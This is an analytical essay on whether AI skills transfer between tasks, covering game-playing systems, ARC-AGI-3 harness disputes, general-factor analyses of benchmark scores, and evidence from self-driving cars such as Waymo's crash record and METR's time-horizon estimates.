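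For decades, each famous game seemed to need its own kind of program. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2026) recounts how programmers relied on exhaustive look-ahead like Deep Blue's until a sampling search introduced in 2006 worked much better in Go. In 2013, a neural network learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. AlphaGo then combined this kind of learning with the sampling search.

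DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced many game-specific methods with a single procedure for learning chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It starts with random weights and plays against itself, using a sampling search to choose its moves. Its neural network learns to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. With almost the same settings for each game, and thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess in four hours and the leading shogi program in two. At Go, it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. People had to give AlphaZero the rules of each game, but its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves and mastered 57 Atari games as well as Go, chess and shogi.

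Training for each game began with new random weights, so these results show that one learning method is enough for all the games, but not that learning chess would help with Go.

A general method can produce a narrow skill even within one game. Luo and colleagues describe Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. These levels can reveal when an agent has memorised its training levels instead of learning to play the game.

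### One network for many games

In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one network of about 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. This showed that one network could store many skills, but not that learning one helped with another. To test for transfer, DeepMind left a few tasks out of training, then gave the network a small number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training helped with some of these tasks but gave no advantage over starting from scratch on the Atari game *Boxing*, possibly because the game looks so different from the others.

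Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer, from the same year, is a cleaner experiment because every task was an Atari game. One network learned 41 games from recordings of other programs playing them. The researchers then trained it on five new games, using 1% of the recordings available for each. It did better than networks without the earlier training, but the comparison didn't include a network pretrained on something unrelated. The gain may therefore not have come from learning Atari games specifically, since even pretraining on random sequences can help with a later control task.

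In 2024, DeepMind tested more directly whether training on other games helps, using the first version of SIMA. An agent trained on nine games followed instructions in them better than agents each trained on only one. Agents trained on all the games except one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as agents trained only on that game. Many of these games have similar controls and instructions, such as walking to an object or picking it up, so this is near transfer.

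SIMA 2, released in 2025, did much better than its predecessor in games it had not trained on. But it was also built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had already learned a great deal about games and other subjects. We therefore can't infer from the improvement how much training on one game helped with another.

NitroGen is a network trained on a large collection of video games. When it had only a little data from a new game, this earlier training raised its success at combat tasks by up to 52% relative to a network trained from scratch. The gain was about 25% for navigation and only about 5% for tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics. Combat and navigation are similar in many games, so we would expect these results if the network mostly reused particular skills rather than a general ability to solve problems.

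### Which kinds of practice transfer

Meng and colleagues put 179 visual tasks and games on one platform, Gym-V, which made it easier to compare many pairs of tasks. They used it to train a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

In one experiment, Meng and colleagues used six categories of puzzle that the model answers in a single turn. "Cognition" covers tasks such as mental rotation and completing patterns, "algorithmic" tasks involve working through a procedure on a grid, and "graphs" are networks of points and lines. For each category, they held back two tasks, trained a copy of the model on the rest, and tested it on the held-back tasks from all six. The scores run from 0 to 100, and these are the changes from the untrained model:

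| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

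Training in one category improved scores in another in 25 of the 30 possible cases. Meng and colleagues conclude that broad training transfers but that narrow training, such as training on geometry, can do harm. Many geometry tasks mainly require estimating one quantity from a picture, such as an area, so the model may learn to read off an answer when it should work through several steps. The largest loss was in puzzles, where geometry training reduced the score from 7.5 to 4.1.

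They measure the breadth of transfer by training a model on one category and adding up its gains across all categories. Training on cognition gives the highest total, 33.1, and training on geometry gives the lowest, 17.1. But these totals include the gain in the training category itself. Without that gain, cognition drops from first to fifth, with 16.4, and algorithmic tasks lead with 27.8. This comparison is also somewhat unfair to cognition, because the cognition tests were the easiest to improve on and only cognition's total excludes them. The order of the higher-scoring categories is therefore unreliable, but geometry comes last either way.

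The categories differ in subject as well as breadth, so narrowness may not have been the problem. A better test would be to train one model on a few kinds of logic task and another on many kinds, with the same total amount of training.

The logic scores suggest another explanation for many of the gains. Every kind of training raised the logic score by at least 5.8 points, and training on puzzles or algorithmic tasks raised it slightly more than training on logic did. If the model had mainly learned principles of logic, training on logic should have raised the score clearly more than the other kinds did. The model may instead have learned to give answers in the required format, or to read grids more carefully. Training copies of the model on the same tasks with random rewards would help to distinguish these explanations.

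Meng and colleagues also note that logic training raised cognition scores by 11.0 points, whereas cognition training raised logic scores by only 5.8. They take this as a sign that some skills are prerequisites for others. But training in other categories raised cognition scores by 9.7 points on average and logic scores by 7.8, so part of the difference comes from the tests.

Another experiment used four games that take many turns. In *FrozenLake*, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In *2048*, the player slides numbered tiles together to merge them, and in *Sokoban* the player pushes boxes onto targets. The fourth was *Minesweeper*. Each copy of the model trained on one game and then played all four:

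| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Eleven of the twelve effects on other games were positive, but most were small compared with the effect of training on the game itself. For example, training on other games improved Minesweeper performance at most 16% as much as training on Minesweeper did. For FrozenLake, the maximum was 46%.

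Training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to make cautious, local moves, while 2048 requires keeping the whole board in order. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Resemblance between the games doesn't explain the pattern very well. Sokoban and FrozenLake both involve moving around a grid, yet training on Minesweeper, which doesn't, improved performance on FrozenLake more than training on Sokoban did. Minesweeper and FrozenLake do both involve avoiding hazards, whether hidden or visible. However, the untrained model scored almost nothing on three of the games, so just learning to make valid moves could have produced some of the gain.

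These results are also limited evidence about transfer, because each column of the puzzle table depends on only two held-back tasks and neither table gives a margin of error. A change of −0.1 or −0.3 could easily be noise, but the large gains in FrozenLake are unlikely to be.

### Games as training for mathematics

Playing games may even make a language model better at mathematics. In 2025, Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues had a model with four billion weights play against copies of itself at Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with a three-card deck. They reported gains of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games helped less. The researchers suggest that the model learned habits from poker that are also useful in mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

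However, reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics without teaching it anything new. Also in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a model from the same Qwen family at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families mostly gained little from random rewards. The training seems to have brought out methods that the Qwen model had already learned. Training on poker could have had the same effect, so the best comparison would be a copy of the model that plays just as many hands but wins or loses at random.

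In another experiment from 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a vision-language model on the game *Snake* and on a game about rotated objects. The model improved at mathematics problems with pictures, although the training contained no equations or worked solutions. *Snake*, which requires tracking positions on a grid, helped more with coordinates, while the rotation game helped more with angles and lengths. This pattern suggests that each game strengthened a skill that some of the mathematics problems also required, since a general improvement in answering questions wouldn't produce it.

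Chess has produced less convincing results. As mentioned earlier, chess training raised a language model's scores on some reasoning tests but lowered them on others. In 2025, Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues found it difficult even to teach language models chess. They rewarded the models for each move according to its rating by a specialised chess network. This worked better than rewarding only the best move, but all the models stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers concluded that the models had started with too little knowledge of chess, and that reinforcement learning couldn't make up for this.

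### Chess without a chess program

For several years, language models' chess did not improve along with their other abilities, which suggests that they don't apply one general skill to everything. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1750, the level of a good club player, when users gave it the moves so far and asked it to continue the list. Many later chatbots played much worse and often attempted illegal moves, even though they were better at almost everything else.

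Training data is a likely reason for the strong play. OpenAI researchers disclosed in 2023 that the data for GPT-4 included records of games between players rated 1800 or higher. Training a model to hold conversations may also make it harder for the model to use what it learned from such records. Either way, the model's skill at chess depended on something more specific than its general capability.

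Models that reason at length before answering have done better at chess. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. The standard of play was still low. ChessArena, which tested models that year, found that none could beat a program that imitates amateurs rated about 1100, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

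These results are too old to show how well the best models of late 2026 play chess. They do show that a model could write working software and explain advanced mathematics but still play chess poorly, so those abilities were a poor guide to its chess strength.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed to make stored knowledge of particular games less useful. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that about 500 members of the public took part in testing and that people can solve all the games.

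The non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, when the best AI score was 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

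That software, called a *harness*, had already caused a dispute. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at the games than its official score suggested. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept it and, when the record became too long, summarised older material instead of cutting it off. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

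According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Both sides have a point. A test that discards a model's reasoning after every move understates what the model can do, but if each company chooses its own settings, a higher score might come from better software around the model.

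For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize ran both with different limits on how much the model could reason:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
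| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even the lowest score was 34 points above the best score with the Standard harness. Astra's main obstacle was apparently keeping track of what it had already worked out. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

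The scores have kept rising. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list omits the harness used for each score. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95%, is close to Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores may not be comparable with those from before September.

Systems that did well on one kind of reasoning test didn't always do well at these games. ARC Prize's two earlier tests use static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 97.5% on the first test and scored 92.5% and 90.4% on the second, but Opus 5 did nearly four times as well on the interactive games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the second test and 2.6% on the games. The harness may explain some of these gaps,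 but a system that can infer a rule from prepared examples may also be bad at working out what to try next.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a player needs in a new game, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the measure doesn't count experience from before the game, and Astra had far more of that than any person. It also leaves out the cost of computation. The highest-scoring run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

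In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps of its plan in a compact code of its own. In another setup, where it could run programs, it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. Astra could play a range of games because it could write a suitable program for each, but the programs were specialised, and the maze program would be no use in most of the other games.

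These results are hard to reconcile with a collection of narrow skills that don't transfer. They don't show whether Astra uses the same internal process in each game, since notes and programs are products of that process. The games are also less novel than they may seem. Some are public, so developers can practise on them and make imitations, and a model that has learned how such games usually work has an advantage on the hidden ones.

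ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and completely predictable rules. The games also wait for the player to move, and Astra did far worse at other small games when those didn't wait.

### A general factor in AI test scores

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. Researchers summarise this with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share of the variation that this first component explains is:

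share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair among four tests has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component captures 3.7 ÷ 4, or about 93%, of the variation. If the four tests are unrelated, it still captures 25%, because it can always capture one test's worth of variation. With twelve unrelated tests it would capture only 8%, so percentages from different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

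*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 language models on 14 tests, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of the main tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

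That doesn't mean AI models have a more unified intelligence than people. Krakauer's models range from weak early ones to much stronger recent ones that are better at everything. A group of people aged five to 25 would also show unusually strong correlations. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each test's scores, the share fell from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has risen and fallen. On four tests, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then 80%, then 64% for models released from September 2024. The last figure is based on only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% on the five main tests, although each of those periods included just seven models.

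Krakauer thinks the companies' models became more specialised as they adopted different designs and started to use tools. Alternatively, the tests may have become too easy, as the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, so the correlations fall even if the models are no more specialised than before.

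Krakauer also removed the general factor, after which seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative. He interprets this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but negative correlations are almost inevitable here. The general factor gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and higher scores on some tests have to be offset by lower scores on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate science and school mathematics with programming, are more informative.

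*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a larger and more recent analysis, found a strong general factor in results from a public leaderboard from July 2026. The data included 96 complete sets of scores on twelve tests, with some sets coming from the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component explained 79% of the variation, and a standard statistical test gave no good evidence for a second factor. If the arrival of reasoning models had broken up the general factor, as Krakauer's last four models seemed to suggest, the change should have been visible in these scores.

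Zhu also tested whether the general factor helps with prediction. Four of the tests imitate paid work or tasks involving tools. A model's average on the other eleven tests predicted 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, though some other prediction methods did worse with the extra numbers. So one number captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all.

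Release date also accounts for part of this. After adjusting for it, Zhu found that the first of three factors explained 60% of the variation the tests shared, down from 75%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

Results are more mixed for AI agents, which complete tasks over many steps. *Messier* (2026) combined results for 55 models on five groups of agent tests, and one component explained 55% of the variation. When the researchers instead compared the models' ranks on 9 to 28 separate tests, one component explained only 25% to 34%. Many models had taken few of the tests, which can weaken the apparent correlations. An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, so the same model may do well on one test and badly on another for reasons that have little to do with its abilities.

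A model can be much stronger at some tasks than others even when a general factor is strong. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, an older Qwen model scored 73.5 at navigating three-dimensional scenes, compared with 43.2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On algorithmic puzzles, Claude led 60.7 to 28.5.

The research organisation Epoch AI goes a step further and puts models on a single scale, its Capabilities Index. The method behind it, as Zhu describes, combined 38 tests and 179 models. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

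expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is two units above the difficulty and the slope is 1, it should score 88%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the index can compare an old model with a new one through other models that share tests with each.

The index is convenient for tracking progress, but its design assumes that one number is enough and does not test this. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, reported in 2025 that after accounting for general capability, the clearest remaining difference in the scores was between models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and models with the opposite profile. He called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were the best examples of the first kind.

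None of these analyses can explain why the scores rise together, since larger models with more training data can improve at many separate skills at once. In an earlier analysis of 591 models, which Zhu cites, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights. The tests also consist mostly of questions and computer tasks, so the factor predicts a new model's results on similar tests well but is a much poorer guide to whether the model could drive a car.

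## Self-driving cars as a test case

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the public couldn't hire a taxi with nobody at the wheel until 2020. If chess and driving depend on one capacity, that delay needs an explanation. Driving is also useful for studying transfer between tasks, because developers now build some driving systems by taking models trained on general data about the world and training them to drive.

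### From steering across America to a taxi service

In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a van that drove itself at low speed. In 1995, two researchers from the university travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan. Its computer steered for 98% of the 2,850 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2004, the US military's research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project later became Waymo, which opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

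How far driving lagged behind chess depends on what we count as success. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov despite losing one of the six games and drawing three. Two years earlier, a car had steered itself for 98% of the way across a continent, which was arguably as impressive. But a car that needs help for 2% of a journey still needs a driver.

Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Remote staff can advise a car when its software is uncertain what to do, so the cars don't operate entirely on their own.

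### The crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The gap is proportionally wider for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance.

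Waymo did this analysis itself, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes a list of the crashes so others can check its work. The human figures come from police records, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

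An earlier peer-reviewed comparison covering 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's own researchers led that study too. The most independent check is the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It found that the crash rate per mile was falling, although the number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars.

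These comparisons don't cover freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out, and they provide little evidence about deaths. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates precisely. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* recounts that the company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled its fleet in June to change the software, and returned in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according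 to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too. The company says the Burlingame incident involved no collision or injuries.

### Why driving took longer than chess

Regulation explains little of the delay. Arizona has let companies run driverless cars with few formalities since 2018, but Waymo took another two years to open its service to the public there. In 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways outside California, where the California DMV had no power to make it do so.

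The reliability that driving demands explains much more. The human benchmark for serious crashes in Waymo's cities is 0.21 per million miles, or one in nearly five million miles. If a car crashed at that rate r, its chance of driving m million miles without a serious crash would be e^(−rm). The chance falls to 5% at 14.3 million miles, so a company needs at least that many miles without a serious crash to be reasonably confident that its cars are safer than people. For deaths, it needs roughly 250 million miles. Engineers can establish in an afternoon that a chess program is better than its opponent. Better cars are also harder to improve, because they drive further between mistakes that engineers can learn from.

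Perception was long a serious obstacle for self-driving cars. Computers were bad at recognising objects in photographs until neural networks improved in the 2010s. Deep Blue didn't have to see the board, because an operator typed in Kasparov's moves. Perception now seems less of an obstacle. Waymo's cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, which would be hard to achieve if they often failed to see people.

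Self-driving cars also seem to cope well with other drivers. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where a car has to judge what everyone else is about to do, is 96% lower than the human benchmark. Their rate of rear-end crashes is only 48% lower, but a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

Rare events are a better explanation for the failures that remain. Besides the construction zone incidents, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars have passed school buses that had their stop signs out, entered flooded streets, shut down during a power cut and disrupted traffic during Fourth of July fireworks. In most of these cases, the car has to recognise the objects in front of it and also work out what they mean for other drivers, as with a line of cones or a weaving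 police car.

Rarity alone doesn't make a situation hard, though. A person who has seen a few closed roads can usually recognise the next one, even if the cones and signs are arranged differently. If a driving system needs examples of each arrangement, its trouble with rare events and its lack of a general capacity are the same problem. The freeway incidents are some evidence for this, because they continued after Waymo changed its software to prevent them. But people drive into closed work zones too, and without a human rate for comparison, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

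The lack of a general capacity can't have been the main obstacle to self-driving in cities. Waymo's cars carry passengers through ordinary streets with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, though nobody claims the cars could learn chess.

The delay between computer chess and self-driving cars may need less explaining than it seems to. Go has complete rules, an exact simulator, harmless failures and no licensing requirement, yet computers took 19 years longer to beat a top professional at Go than to beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's methods suited chess but didn't work well even on another board game. We should therefore expect long gaps between domains whenever engineers have to find a new method for each one.

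### METR's comparison of domains

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared how fast they improve in different domains. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for software, mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. In software and reasoning tasks, they were doubling every 2 to 6 months. The time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but needs a person ready to take over, was doubling only about every 20 months.

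Over five years, 0.6 doublings a year multiplies the horizon by 8, while three doublings a year multiplies it by about 33,000.

METR had to adapt its method for driving because a drive, unlike a test question, has no right answer. A *disengagement* is when the human takes over from the system, and METR counted an hour of driving without one as success at an hour-long task. It converted distances into times by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

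Suppose a car averages 200 miles between disengagements, half of them in cities and half on highways. The 100 city miles take 3.33 hours and the 100 highway miles take 1.67, so the average time between disengagements is 5 hours. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving for t hours without one is:

e^(−t/5)

The probability that the car drives for t hours without a disengagement is one half when t is 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 hours. This is the car's time horizon. It is shorter than the 5-hour average because a few very long drives without a disengagement pull the average up.

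The data for these estimates came from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from tracking apps. Owners choose when to turn the system on, and METR acknowledges that they may do so mainly in conditions the system can handle. A more serious problem is that Tesla probably wasn't the leader. METR thinks Waymo was far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need.

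Waymo's crash record can't substitute for disengagement data, because crashes and disengagements are very different kinds of failure. A supervised car might disengage every few hours and still go years without injuring anyone, since its driver takes over when something goes wrong. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and 30 mph, METR's formula would give Waymo a horizon of about 34,000 hours, or nearly four years of continuous driving.

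The word "task" also means something different in driving. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a long task is one that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of a ten-hour drive consists of short, fairly independent situations, so a ten-hour horizon in driving mainly measures how rarely the car makes mistakes. In software, it measures whether a system can complete a complicated piece of work. A slow rise in the driving horizon and a fast rise in the software horizon therefore don't measure the same ability.

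METR has kept its software estimates up to date but had not added a new driving estimate by September 2026. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog post, uses data from the same website up to June 2026 and finds faster progress, with the distance between disengagements doubling about every 0.97 years. It counts only critical disengagements, which happened about every 128 miles with an early version of the driving software and every 1,950 miles with the latest.

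This estimate is fragile because it rests on six points, and the two newest, both from the same major version, carry about three-quarters of the weight. The website's data can also mislead. One release in the latest version appeared to manage 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, and the releases after it seemed to do far worse. The post argues convincingly that the peak came from a small number of unusually smooth drives. Still, the direction of the update is believable, and 0.6 doublings a year is probably too slow for the period since METR's estimate.

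If the mileage is split equally between city and highway, 1,950 miles converts to a horizon of about 34 hours. METR considers its software measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the driving horizon might now look as long as those of the best software agents. Tesla's system still needs a person watching the road, so comparing absolute horizons across domains means little.

The comparison of growth rates is also weak evidence about transfer, because different companies trained the driving systems and the language models that improved at software and mathematics. METR's results for computer use are more informative because they come from the same general models. In early 2025, these models had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when operating websites and desktop programs than when writing software or answering questions. In one of the tests, inaccurate mouse clicks contributed to over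 75% of the failures examined, often after the model had worked out the right steps. The models' planning carried over to the new task but was of little use without accurate clicking.

### The teenager who learns in tens of hours

Yann LeCun has often argued that AI lacks something people have, because a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. British learners average more than that, with about 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice, but driving systems use far more. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model whose developers could draw on 203,117 hours of recorded driving, about 3,000 times as much as the average British learner gets.

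The usual reply is that the teenager started learning long before the first lesson. By the age of 16, people have been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. They have learned to judge speed and distance, to guess where a pedestrian is heading and to cross roads safely, and many have ridden a bicycle in traffic. Measured against all that experience, Waymo's recordings amount to a little over twice as many hours. (EMMA didn't use all of them in full, as its developers took one moment from each 30-second recording.)

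Teenagers also aren't very good drivers when they pass the test. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. A few dozen hours of practice are enough for a licence, but not for the safety record Waymo needed before it could remove the driver.

LeCun accepts that prior learning matters. He thinks people learn quickly because they have already built a model of how the world works, largely by watching it, and that AI systems need a better way to do the same. The disagreement is about whether a machine can get this background knowledge from the text, images and video that general models train on. If it can, a driving system that starts from a general model should need much less driving data than one trained from scratch.

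None of this suggests that chess would help. Most of the teenager's preparation for driving comes from moving around among other people, which is far more like driving than any board game is.

### Driving systems built on general models

EMMA is one of the few systems whose developers made this comparison directly. They built it from a small version of Google's Gemini. It receives camera images, the car's recent positions and an instruction such as "turn left", and it writes the coordinates of the path it would take as ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues trained one copy that started with Gemini's weights and another that started with random weights, both on the same public dataset, which contains about six hours of driving. They then compared the predicted paths with what the human driver had done over the next three seconds:

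| Starting point | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.37 m |
| Gemini's weights | 0.32 m |
| Gemini's weights, then Waymo's own driving data | 0.29 m |

Starting from Gemini reduced the error by about 14%, and the extra driving data reduced it by another 9%. The first two copies differ only in their starting weights, so the 14% reduction is good evidence that Gemini's earlier training was useful.

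But the test is a weak measure of driving. A simple network that uses the car's own motion and no camera images scores 0.35 m, better than the randomly initialised copy of EMMA. Cars usually keep moving much as they were, so a system can do well without detecting what is on the road. The model also never controls a car in this test, whereas in real driving a small error changes what the cameras record next and can lead to a larger error. The comparison also lacked a copy pretrained on unrelated data, and such pretraining can help with a control task even when the data are random sequences.

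We also don't know whether Gemini's contribution would matter much with thousands of hours of driving data instead of six. In the Python experiments described earlier, the effective data transferred grew much more slowly than the amount of Python available. On a larger planning test, EMMA's average error at five seconds was 0.681 m, compared with 0.628 m for a specialised model called Wayformer. EMMA beat Wayformer, with an error of 0.610 m, only after training on Waymo's huge private collection. The comparison was somewhat unfair to EMMA, which had only camera images and the car's own motion to work from. It also didn't include a randomly initialised copy of EMMA, so we can't tell how much Gemini added.

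Writing down its reasoning before predicting a path improved EMMA's planning by 6.7% on Waymo's private data. Most of the gain came from naming the objects that mattered and choosing a general course of action, such as keeping the current speed. Describing the weather and the road made no difference. However, the training examples for this reasoning came partly from specialised perception and prediction models and partly from the path the human driver went on to take, so EMMA was also learning from extra information about driving.

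Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, examined what a general model contributes by training two driving systems with the same design of planner. One planner received its view of the road from a vision-language model, and the other from a network trained only on images. The test scores each planned path out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and comfort. The system with the vision-language model scored 90.80 and the other 88.88.

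The average hides a more interesting difference. Ang and colleagues examined 279 scenes in which one system did very well and the other very badly:

| Type of scene | Vision-language model better | Vision-only network better |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lane-keeping | 37 | 55 |
| Intersections | 58 | 20 |
| Curves, merges and ramps | 23 | 15 |
| Work zones and cones | 12 | 3 |
| Narrow or unclear road edges | 34 | 10 |
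| Hidden or crowded views | 12 | 0 |

The vision-language model helped most where a driver has to interpret the scene, including work zones, where Waymo has had a lot of trouble. Fifteen work zones are too few for a precise estimate, but the model had a clear advantage across the more complex scenes, winning 139 out of 187.

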